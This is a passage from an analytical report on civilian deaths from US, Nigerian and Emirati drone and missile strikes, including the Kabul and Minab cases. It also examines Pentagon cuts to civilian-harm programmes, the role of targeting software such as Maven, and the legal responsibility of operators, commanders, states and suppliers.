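| Several trips across the city | A suspicious route between contacts | He drove colleagues to work and on errands |
| Men carefully loading the car | Loading explosives | They loaded containers of water for his household |
| A second, larger blast after the missile hit | Proof of a bomb in the car | Weapons experts saw no damage consistent with one |

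Shortly before five in the afternoon, Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his home, and children came out to meet him. A Hellfire missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

CENTCOM announced that it had removed an imminent threat to the airport. It said that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a large amount of explosive material, and that it had no indications of civilian casualties but was still assessing. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous" and said that at least one of the dead was an Islamic State facilitator. Military documents that the New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit show that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and concluded within about three hours that at least three children were dead.

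The newspaper's reporters had evidence that the drone crews lacked. They obtained security-camera footage from Ahmadi's office, which showed him filling the containers with a hose, and interviewed his colleagues and family. On 17 September, 19 days after the strike, CENTCOM's commander admitted it was a "tragic mistake" and that all ten dead were civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had played no part in the strike, then reviewed it. In November he reported finding no violation of law, including the law of war, and blamed execution errors, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. His team also noticed the child who was visible about two minutes before the launch. He recommended that strike teams include someone assigned to challenge the prevailing view, and that they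 check more carefully for civilians. His full report is classified.

In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted two senior commanders' advice to punish no one. The Pentagon said that the procedure had broken down and that no one had been negligent enough to discipline. The decision left no one answerable for ten deaths, though it may be fair to each person involved, because each made a small mistake while expecting another bombing. The Pentagon promised the family condolence payments, without disclosing the amount, and help in leaving Afghanistan.

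Watching Ahmadi for longer probably made the mistake worse. Nearly all of an innocent man's errands would have fitted the theory, so each hour of watching seemed to confirm it. Checking who occupied the office where he spent much of the day would have been a better test, because the aid organisation's name on the building was evidence independent of the theory.

### What the Pentagon has cut and kept since 2025

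The Kabul strike led the Biden administration to expand this work. A 2022 action plan placed civilian harm specialists in military commands and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise them. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the plan in May 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspector general saw progress until 2025, when officials proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not announce a decision on the proposals, but the Pentagon stopped funding part of the programme.

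| Part of the system | What has happened to it |
|---|---|
| The 2023 instruction | Apparently still in force; AFRICOM's website cites it |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Cut from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year |
| CENTCOM's civilian harm team | Cut from ten people to one |
| Database for tracking civilian harm | Funding stopped |
| Annual report to Congress | Still produced; the 2026 edition was three months late |
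| AFRICOM's quarterly reports | Latest one covers the period to June 2025 |
| AFRICOM's casualty estimates after strikes | Stopped in 2025 |

The staff figures come from The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and the account of the database's loss comes from The Intercept (2026). The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Current and former staff told ProPublica that the department considered the programme inconsistent with Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". He believes such safeguards hinder troops. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith telling an Army leader that the department had "completely defunded" the programme and was breaking the law. Just Security also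 concludes that the Pentagon is violating federal law and its own policy.

The cuts came as the workload grew. According to Singh and Ali (2026), the Pentagon assessed that its operations killed 153 civilians and wounded 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two wounded in 2024. All of those 2025 casualties came from three strikes in Yemen in April. CENTCOM was still assessing 15 other incidents there in February 2026. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 civilians killed in the Yemen campaign, and the unfinished assessments may explain some of the difference.

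The same report recorded no civilian deaths from the strikes on suspected drug boats. *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with officials' position that they need not identify everyone on board. If a terrorist designation makes the whole crew combatants, the count is zero because of that designation, not because anyone investigated who they were.

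AFRICOM used to state how many people it thought each strike in Somalia had killed. It stopped in 2025, citing operational security. In Capital FM's *AFRICOM still ‘very transparent’, Langley says amid casualty disclosure concerns* (2025), General Michael Langley, then AFRICOM's commander, said that the command was "still very transparent" and that anyone could report harm through its website. Loucks, who managed counter-terrorism aid at the State Department, compared AFRICOM's announcements from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and found that all of them, including those that gave casualty figures, ended with the same sentence about protecting details of units and equipment. That makes the security explanation less convincing, though militants could still learn something from a death count.

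Loucks describes the quarterly reports as voluntary, but under the instruction, commands "will publish" them. A command can skip a report if it had no new, open or newly completed cases that quarter. AFRICOM's *Civilian Harm Report* shows that one case was still open at the end of June 2025, so AFRICOM could not have used this exemption for the following quarter. The commander may also withhold a report for reasons such as security, but AFRICOM's website gives no such reason.

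### Jamaame, November 2025

AFRICOM confirmed that it struck the area around Jamaame, a town in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025, during a ground attack by Somali troops. The Guardian (2026) used photographs, video, X-rays of wounded children and interviews to reconstruct the second day. It concluded that at least 12 civilians had died, eight of them children. The dead included a pregnant woman and her four sons. Witnesses counted at least 15 explosions and said that missiles also hit a Qur'an school. The newspaper found no sign of an investigation, and AFRICOM would not give it a casualty assessment.

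AFRICOM has since completed an assessment of reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, a summary of an Al Jazeera report. The command found that the information did not meet a "preponderance-of-evidence" standard for linking the deaths to American strikes. It did not specify whether its staff had interviewed survivors, relatives, hospital workers or local officials. It said it could resume the assessment if new information emerged.

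The evidence that civilians died is strong. Drop Site News' *U.S. Airstrikes, Somali Troops Killed at Least Seven Children* separately counted at least 11 dead, partly from lists of names compiled by two community leaders. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12, but its figure covers several episodes of fighting from 16 to 18 November, so it does not confirm the other counts.

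It is harder to establish who killed them. The Guardian's witnesses blamed missiles and ruled out mortars. Mohammed Hassan Abdulle, who lost his wife and baby daughter, told Drop Site News that he saw mortar fire from across the river and about six bombs from the sky, and did not know who was responsible. He said shrapnel hit them as his wife carried the baby, and she died later in a hospital 40 miles away. The Guardian, which apparently interviewed the same man, reports that both bodies lay under the ruins of his home. Its witnesses said al-Shabaab had never entered the town, while Drop Site News describes Jamaame as a long-held al-Shabaab stronghold.

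Such contradictions are common after an attack, and translation may explain some of them. They are a good reason to interview Abdulle again and to examine the metal fragments still in the wounded, which could show whether a mortar or a missile caused the injuries. The drones' video would help even more, since AFRICOM should know where and when each of its weapons landed.

The wording of the standard could also have affected the result. If AFRICOM thought a bomb and a mortar were equally likely to have killed someone, the claim would fail an ordinary preponderance test but count as probable harm under the 2023 instruction. AFRICOM may have applied the instruction but described it loosely.

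Judging each explosion separately can hide harm too. Suppose the victims died in five explosions, and an assessor thinks each had a 40% chance of being American. The assessor would attribute none of them to the United States, but if the five are independent, the chance that at least one was American is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. The instruction lets a command assess connected operations together, which would avoid this mistake. AFRICOM has neither explained which method it used nor released the evidence.

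The Guardian reports that by June, no American or Somali official had contacted the bereaved families. The Pentagon has $3 million a year for condolence payments but has paid nothing to families in Somalia.

### Tudun Biri, December 2023

Nigeria admitted a comparable mistake much faster. On the night of 3 December 2023, an army drone bombed villagers celebrating the Prophet Muhammad's birthday in Tudun Biri, in Kaduna state. A second bomb hit people who had come to help. The national emergency agency counted 85 dead, and Amnesty International reported at least 120.

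The army acknowledged responsibility within about a day and said its troops had mistaken the gathering for movements of armed militants. The Kabul analysts had misread Ahmadi's errands in a similar way. The army chief went to the village and apologised, and President Bola Tinubu ordered an investigation. In April 2024 the military announced that two officers would face a court martial.

Nigeria announced a trial of two officers, which went further than anything the Pentagon did after the Kabul strike. But no verdict appears to be public, so it is unclear whether either officer was convicted or even tried. Nigeria also did not publish a full account of what the drone operators saw, or a standard of proof that outsiders could hold it to. The government promised to rebuild the village, which helps the survivors but does not explain how the operators mistook a religious festival for a group of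 fighters.

### Minab, February 2026

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The strike is the best-documented case in which targeting software may have contributed to an error, although it happened in a war between states rather than a counter-terrorism operation.

The death toll from the strike on the Iranian school is disputed, and the United States has not confirmed a number. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* gives at least 175. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students were killed.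 Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* cites Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths, as well as a journalist who objects that all such figures come from the regime.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that several failures had combined. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the American target database still listed it as part of that compound. Staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time needed for some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

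| Failure the officials described | Kind of failure | Record that would show how much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed the school as a military site | Stale data | The entry's history and the date of its last check |
| An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in an unconnected system | Poor data sharing | Who could read the note, and who did |
| Maven recommended the site for the first day | Software working from wrong data | The inputs, the ranking and the reasons displayed |
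| Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information | Human reliance on software | What the screen showed and what staff had learned in training |
| The order for a massive first day left little time | Command decision | The time each person spent on the file |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Staffing and planning | The invitation lists and minutes of planning meetings |

Dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense because the school would probably have survived if any one of several checks had worked. Correct data would have kept the site off Maven's list. A person who looked at commercial satellite pictures from 2018 could have seen a soccer pitch and playground markings.

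The software's role is particularly hard to judge. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be right in a narrow sense, since a program can correctly rank a building as a naval facility if its data labels the building as one. But after the strike Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that the check was feasible before the war. Leaving it out was a design choice, and staff who assumed it existed made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning from Maven as confirmation.

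The cuts may have mattered less than critics assume. Reviews by civilian harm specialists were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether the specialists would have raised doubts about this site.

A general from outside CENTCOM leads the investigation, but CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. In September, Bloomberg cited officials who said the main report had been almost complete for several months. At that time, the Pentagon had not released the report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

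A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went "beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another in the town of Lamerd were war crimes. The mission's findings are not binding.

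### The records an investigator needs

Investigators of a strike that used software have to reconstruct what the program produced that day and what people did with its output. The table lists the main records and the requirements of two American policies, the 2023 instruction on civilian harm and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

| Record | What it would show | What the policies require |
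|---|---|---|
| Raw video, intercepts and location data | What was there to see | Commands must archive accurate data on operations "to the greatest extent practicable"; raw data not named |
| Software version and settings | Whether a rerun tests the same program | The directive requires auditable technology in weapons; no explicit duty to record the version used in each strike |
| Scores and thresholds | How strongly the program backed the target | Not named |
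| What each person saw, and when | Whether a reviewer could have caught the error | Not named |
| Doubts and objections | Whether someone warned the commander | Not named |

The instruction requires commands to keep the reports of their reviews, assessments and investigations. They must also record the date, place and type of each operation they assess, the units and weapons involved, the results and the lessons. These records would let an analyst count how many night strikes killed civilians, but not how many of those strikes began with a software recommendation. Commands were supposed to store the data in a common database, which may be the one the Pentagon has stopped funding.

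US federal records law requires agencies to document their decisions adequately. A lawyer could argue that this includes a software score that helped an officer choose a target. But an explicit rule to keep such scores would be safer, because software often overwrites old results unless it is set to keep them. The Minnesota Protocol, the United Nations' 2016 guidance on investigating suspicious deaths, calls for investigators to preserve evidence, but it is not binding and does not list software records.

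The software version used at the time of a strike matters because programs change quickly, as Maven did in its first field trial. An investigator who ran the same video through the program two weeks later would have been testing different software. If the new version did not mark a vehicle, the investigator could not tell whether the old one had.

Objections are easily lost because they are often spoken rather than written down. Near El Buur, a log that showed only the agreed number of passengers would have hidden the analysts' disagreement. A simple remedy would be to have each analyst enter a count before hearing the others, and to store every count.

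Armed forces can reasonably object that storing everything is expensive and that a detailed log would be useful to an enemy. They could keep full records of every strike and of a random sample of rejected targets, which would show how often reviewers were right to refuse. A secure archive would let cleared investigators examine the records without making them public. Even a short log would have let CENTCOM say what part AI had played in the strikes that killed the student al-Rawi.

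Someone investigating a wrongful detention needs the same match data as a review board, plus the time of each decision to keep holding the person and the reason for it. Since the instruction on civilian harm does not cover detention, a military would have to require these records in its detention rules.

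## Who is legally responsible

A civilian harm assessment does not determine who is legally responsible. International law applies a different test to each party that a prosecutor or a bereaved family might pursue. For the two individuals, the table uses the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| Who | Legal test | State of mind required | How machine advice matters |
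|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Committed a war crime | Intent and knowledge | An honest mistake caused by software can remove intent |
| Commander | Failed to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his control | Knew or should have known | Reports of errors can show that he should have known |
| State | Its officials or forces breached an international duty | None, unless the duty itself requires it | The state answers for its testers and analysts too |
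| Assisting state | Helped another state commit a breach | Knowledge of the circumstances | It may not know what the ally's software does with its data |
| Supplier | Managers helped someone commit a crime | Purpose or knowledge, depending on the court | Both are hard to prove for general-purpose software |

### Operators and commanders

An operator who fires at someone he knows to be a harmless civilian commits a war crime, even under orders. If a false file convinces him that the person is a fighter, his mistake is a defence under the Rome Statute only if it removed the intent or knowledge the crime requires.

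An officer who approves a name in seconds may have formed no belief of his own about the target. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that approving a machine-made profile is not a legal judgement, because the program selects features that may have no legal meaning and the officer never sees the context. She accepts that software which only displays the data leaves room for judgement. Her argument is weaker when the officer can open the call records behind a profile. If he cannot open them, he is also harder to convict, because he had little basis for knowing that the target was a civilian.

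Article 87 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977 requires commanders to prevent breaches of humanitarian law by their troops and to act against those who commit them. Under Article 86, a superior can face criminal or disciplinary action for a subordinate's breach if he knew, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and he did not take all feasible measures within his power.

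Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally responsible if he knew or should have known that forces under his effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures". A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The civilian head of an intelligence agency who never asked about a program's error rate would therefore be harder to convict than a general who did the same.

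If a general keeps using a program after three reports that it confuses policemen with fighters, those reports are good evidence of what he should have known. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute also requires a crime by his subordinates, and software does not count as a subordinate. If the crews honestly believed the program's output, they committed no crime under the Statute that he could have prevented. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I refers to breaches, a broader term than crimes, so it could support disciplinary action for a careless failure to verify targets.

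A prosecutor could instead charge the general with ordering the attacks himself. Israeli officers reportedly knew that 10% of the names Lavender produced were wrong. If the general approves 100 names knowing of that error rate, he should expect about ten mistaken attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. But he can say of each name that he thought the target was probably a fighter. That defence could help him at the ICC, which has read its intent requirement as excluding recklessness alone. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so he would have faced a greater risk of conviction there.

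### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible when a learning machine causes harm that its makers and users could not predict. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

A commander can also escape criminal liability for a mistaken strike when no such machine is involved. In September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, in Afghanistan. The aircraft's thermal video showed people around the tankers, and an informant said by telephone that they were all insurgents. Many were villagers collecting fuel. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were there. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim,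 though the government had voluntarily paid $5,000 to each of about 100 affected families.

The usual reply to the gap is that the state can be responsible when no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for any breach of its international duties by its officials or armed forces. No proof of intent is needed unless the duty itself requires it.

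State responsibility still requires a breach. Many lawyers would say that a reasonable mistake breaks no rule if the attacker first did everything feasible to verify the target. But the state cannot rely only on what the commander knew. If its testers had found that the program mislabelled aid workers and nobody told him, he may have acted reasonably while the state failed to take a feasible precaution. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *McCann*, holding Britain responsible even though its soldiers had honestly believed bad intelligence.

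The duties to test a program, supervise its use and withdraw it when it fails therefore close much of the gap. They cover earlier decisions, such as using a program in Somalia that its developers had tested only in Iraq. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, so a breach of these duties can be punished even if it is not a war crime. After an American aircraft attacked the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

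A gap in legal responsibility remains when a well-tested program fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. An informant's convincing lie leaves the same gap, but a software fault can repeat in hundreds of files before anyone notices. Unforeseeability should therefore stop being an excuse once someone has found the first error and could reasonably have searched for others like it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Extending the idea to target recommendations would compensate families when nobody is at fault, though few governments are likely to agree.

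### Phone data from an ally

Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the assisting state knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it had acted alone. Under the Commission's commentary, the assisting state must also intend its help to facilitate the act, but lawyers dispute whether knowledge alone is enough. The Geneva Conventions also require states to "ensure respect" for their rules. The ICRC reads this as forbidding help that a state expects an ally to use for violations, while the United States reads the duty more narrowly.

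An ally that shares a phone's location may not know whether the result will be a strike, an arrest or more surveillance. Noor Khan, whose father died in the 2011 strike on the meeting at Datta Khel, tried to challenge such sharing in the English courts. Press reports said that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had given the United States location data for drone strikes, and Khan argued that its staff might be assisting murder. In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused to hear the claim, mainly because it would have had to judge American conduct. It made no finding on whether GCHQ had supplied the data.

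### The Ramstein ruling

The curve of the Earth prevents a direct radio link between an American drone pilot and Yemen. Cables carry the pilot's commands to the American air base at Ramstein in Germany, which relays them to the drone, as DW's *US drone war* (2025) explains. The United States told Germany's defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it planned a satellite relay station there to control armed drones. The ministry did not object, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case note for law students.

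On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike killed five men in the Yemeni village of Khashamer. Three were suspected members of al-Qaeda. The others were Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric, and Waleed bin Ali Jaber, a policeman. Their relatives sued Germany in 2014 to stop the use of Ramstein air base for unlawful strikes.

The administrative court in Cologne dismissed the case. In 2019 the appeal court in Münster ordered the government to ensure that American drone operations through the base complied with international law. The Münster judges saw "factual indications" that past strikes had not complied, according to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021). The Federal Administrative Court reversed the order in 2020, finding that the government had taken sufficient diplomatic steps, according to *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) by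 ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation that supported the family. Two relatives then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court.

On 15 July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany has a general duty to protect fundamental human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, including in cases with a foreign element. Individuals can become entitled to enforce this duty, even if they are foreigners living abroad and the danger comes from another state. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) describes this as the first time the court had accepted that possibility for a case set entirely abroad.

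An enforceable duty requires a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate the rules protecting life. The judges wrote that the relay station and Germany's knowledge of it "appear suited" to create a special responsibility. In *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, Frau and Brunner (2026) read this as establishing a sufficient link, but osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left the question open.

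The relatives lost because the court did not find a danger of systematic violations. Isolated violations were not enough to establish that danger, nor was a high number of civilian deaths by itself. Ermert's *Ramstein landmark ruling* cites an estimate by the research institute New America of up to 1,800 deaths from the drone war in Yemen, up to 150 of them civilians. The court also found both the broad American view of who is a lawful target and Germany's acceptance of that view legally tenable. It therefore did not have to decide whether Germany's diplomatic efforts would have met a duty to protect.

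The second condition is very hard for a family to meet. One unlawful death is not enough, and the United States keeps secret most of the evidence that could reveal a pattern. The court also gives great weight to the legal views of the German government, which is the defendant. Supporters of the ruling can reply that foreign policy belongs to elected officials and that a stricter test would let courts interfere with every alliance. DW reports that the defence ministry welcomed the "necessary leeway".

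In February 2026 the court applied the same test when it declined to hear a complaint about German arms exports to Israel. Frau and Brunner were surprised that the court again cited Germany's ability to form alliances, because Germany and Israel have no alliance treaty.

### Strikes that no state admits

A family can't name a defendant if it can't establish who operated the drone that killed their relative. On 10 November 2026, a strike about 35 km from Bosaso, in Somalia's Puntland region, killed Abdirahman Gabayre Dirir, 28, and Awil Anjel Mohamed, 25. A relative said they were gathering frankincense. AFRICOM denied conducting a strike that day, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did not answer the Guardian's questions, according to Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026).

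The evidence points to the UAE. Weapons analysts told the Guardian that a tail fin found at the scene probably came from a GB-25 or GB-50, two small Chinese-made guided bombs, and the UAE has reportedly bought the GB-50. But drones that carry these bombs are spreading in Africa, so the fin does not identify the owner. In Axadle's fuller account of the investigation, Puntland officials said that only American and Emirati forces carry out foreign airstrikes in those mountains, and that Emirati strikes had multiplied over the past year. DeCamp's *US and UAE Launch Airstrikes Against al-Shabaab in Northern Somalia* (2026), however, cites an AFP report that a strike on 20 October was the first known Emirati strike in nearly a year. Both accounts could be right if most of the strikes were secret.

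People who rely on suspicion alone can blame the wrong state for a strike. In September 2025, a drone killed Omar Abdullahi, a clan leader in northern Somalia. Critics blamed the UAE, according to Somaliguardian's *UAE blamed for drone strike that killed Somali clan leader*. Four days after the strike, AFRICOM said that it had killed him and called him an al-Shabaab arms dealer. Residents and Somali officials dispute that description in Drop Site News' *We never feared drones until they killed Omar*.

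A government may also claim responsibility for an attack that another government carried out. In December 2009, an American strike at al-Ma'jalah in Yemen killed 41 civilians and 14 al-Qaeda fighters, according to a Yemeni parliamentary committee. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that, according to a leaked American cable, Yemen had agreed to say its own forces carried out the strike.

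Even if the UAE carried out the November strike, its failure to acknowledge it blocks most legal routes. Neither the UAE nor Somalia belongs to the ICC. The International Court of Justice could hear a Somali claim against the UAE only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. Somalia's government expelled the Emirati ambassador that month and might be willing to sue, but allAfrica's *Des frappes de drone «fantômes» dans les montagnes Golis, les Émirats soupçonnés* reports that the UAE has never officially claimed a strike in the country.

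The United States could share responsibility if it knowingly helped with an unlawful attack. Puntland officials told the Guardian that the two countries exchange target information, and that 22 Somali maritime police officers rotate between their bases at Bosaso to help prepare strikes. AFRICOM says it coordinates with other countries but won't give details. A lawyer would need to know whether the Americans supplied this target and what they knew about it.

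AFRICOM publishes a count of its own strikes, which had reached at least 104 in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). But an American tip that led to an Emirati strike would not appear in that count.

### Claims in American courts

*Kareem v. Haspel* also ended because it was difficult to show who had carried out the strikes. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, said that he had narrowly escaped five airstrikes in Syria in 2016 and that the United States must have put him on a kill list. He sued in 2017 with Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief who had been given a high score by the NSA's SKYNET program.

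In 2018 a federal judge in Washington dismissed Zaidan's claim because the leaked slides suggested that the NSA suspected him, but not that anyone had approved killing him. The judge let part of Kareem's claim proceed because Kareem, as an American citizen, could ask a court to protect his right to due process. The government then invoked the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and in 2019 the judge dismissed the case on that ground.

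In January 2021, the D.C. Circuit replaced that decision with a dismissal for lack of *standing*, the requirement that a claimant plausibly link his injury to the defendant. Several armed forces were bombing that part of Syria, and the judges thought Kareem had not plausibly alleged that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The ruling reasonably applies the usual test, but only the government could have supplied the evidence he lacked.

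The bin Ali Jaber family sued the United States over the Khashamer strike, seeking a declaration that the killings were unlawful but no money. In *Jaber v. United States* (2017), the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case under the *political question* doctrine rather than for lack of standing. The doctrine keeps courts out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. The family argued that they were challenging the legality of one strike, not the policy behind it, but the judges said they could not rule on the strike without second-guessing the President's judgement that it was justified.

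Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote both this opinion and the one in *Latif*. In a separate opinion, she worried that nobody else would check the drone programme either, and called congressional oversight "a joke". German judges had at least examined whether the American legal position was tenable, but neither country's final judgment decided whether the strike that killed Salem and Waleed was lawful.

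### A mistaken detention

Macedonian border officers took Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, off a bus on 31 December 2003, apparently because his name resembled that of an al-Qaeda suspect. They held him in a hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to a prison in Afghanistan. The CIA released him in Albania in May 2004, after realising its mistake. American courts dismissed his claim in 2006 and 2007 to protect state secrets, but he later won in Europe.

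In December 2012 the European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for Khaled el-Masri's detention in a hotel, his abuse by a CIA team at Skopje airport and his later imprisonment in Afghanistan. Macedonia had handed him over when it knew, or should have known, that he faced a real risk of such treatment. Macedonia denied his account, but the court accepted it because of flight records, earlier investigations and a chemical analysis of his hair that was consistent with where he said he had been held. The court awarded him €60,000.

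El-Masri had advantages over the Yemeni family. He survived to describe what happened; Macedonia, the assisting state, had physically held him; and the human rights court could examine Macedonia's conduct without having jurisdiction over the United States. His case is a useful precedent for someone detained on a false watchlist match, if a country under that court's jurisdiction makes the arrest or transfer.

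### Suppliers

The ICC can try a company's managers but not the company. A manager is liable for aiding a crime only if he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a software company can usually point to a lawful purpose for its product. Some national courts accept knowledge instead of purpose. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had sold chemicals to Iraq knowing that it would use them to make mustard gas. Software that stores and searches phone calls has many more innocent uses than those chemicals had in Iraq.

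American law gives military suppliers considerable protection. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor can usually avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A supplier that hid a high error rate could lose this defence, but it might still win because courts also reject many claims that arise from combat. In 1992 an appeal court dismissed a suit by families of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, including claims against companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. The United States later paid the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

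Contractors can lose lawsuits when their own staff take part in abuse. In November 2024 a jury in Virginia ordered CACI, which had supplied interrogators to the American military, to pay $42 million to three men whom guards had mistreated at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. CACI appealed the verdict.

Export law can stop a sale before harm occurs. Since 2021 the European Union has required exporters to notify the authorities if they learn that surveillance technology is meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The authorities then decide whether the sale needs a licence.

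A contract can also let a supplier act without waiting for a court. Anthropic refused certain military uses in advance, while Microsoft acted after reports of misuse. Microsoft's standard terms forbid the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. When the Guardian and its partners reported in August 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, the company hired outside lawyers to investigate. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

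Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records but not the customer's stored data, to protect customer privacy. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, though the company acknowledged it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. A supplier that is not allowed to look at customers' data will struggle to detect a breach of its terms without help from journalists or employees.

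The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article, so the decision may have prevented further use of Microsoft's services without ending the surveillance. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded were not parties to the contract, so they had no right under it to compensation or to have the recordings deleted.
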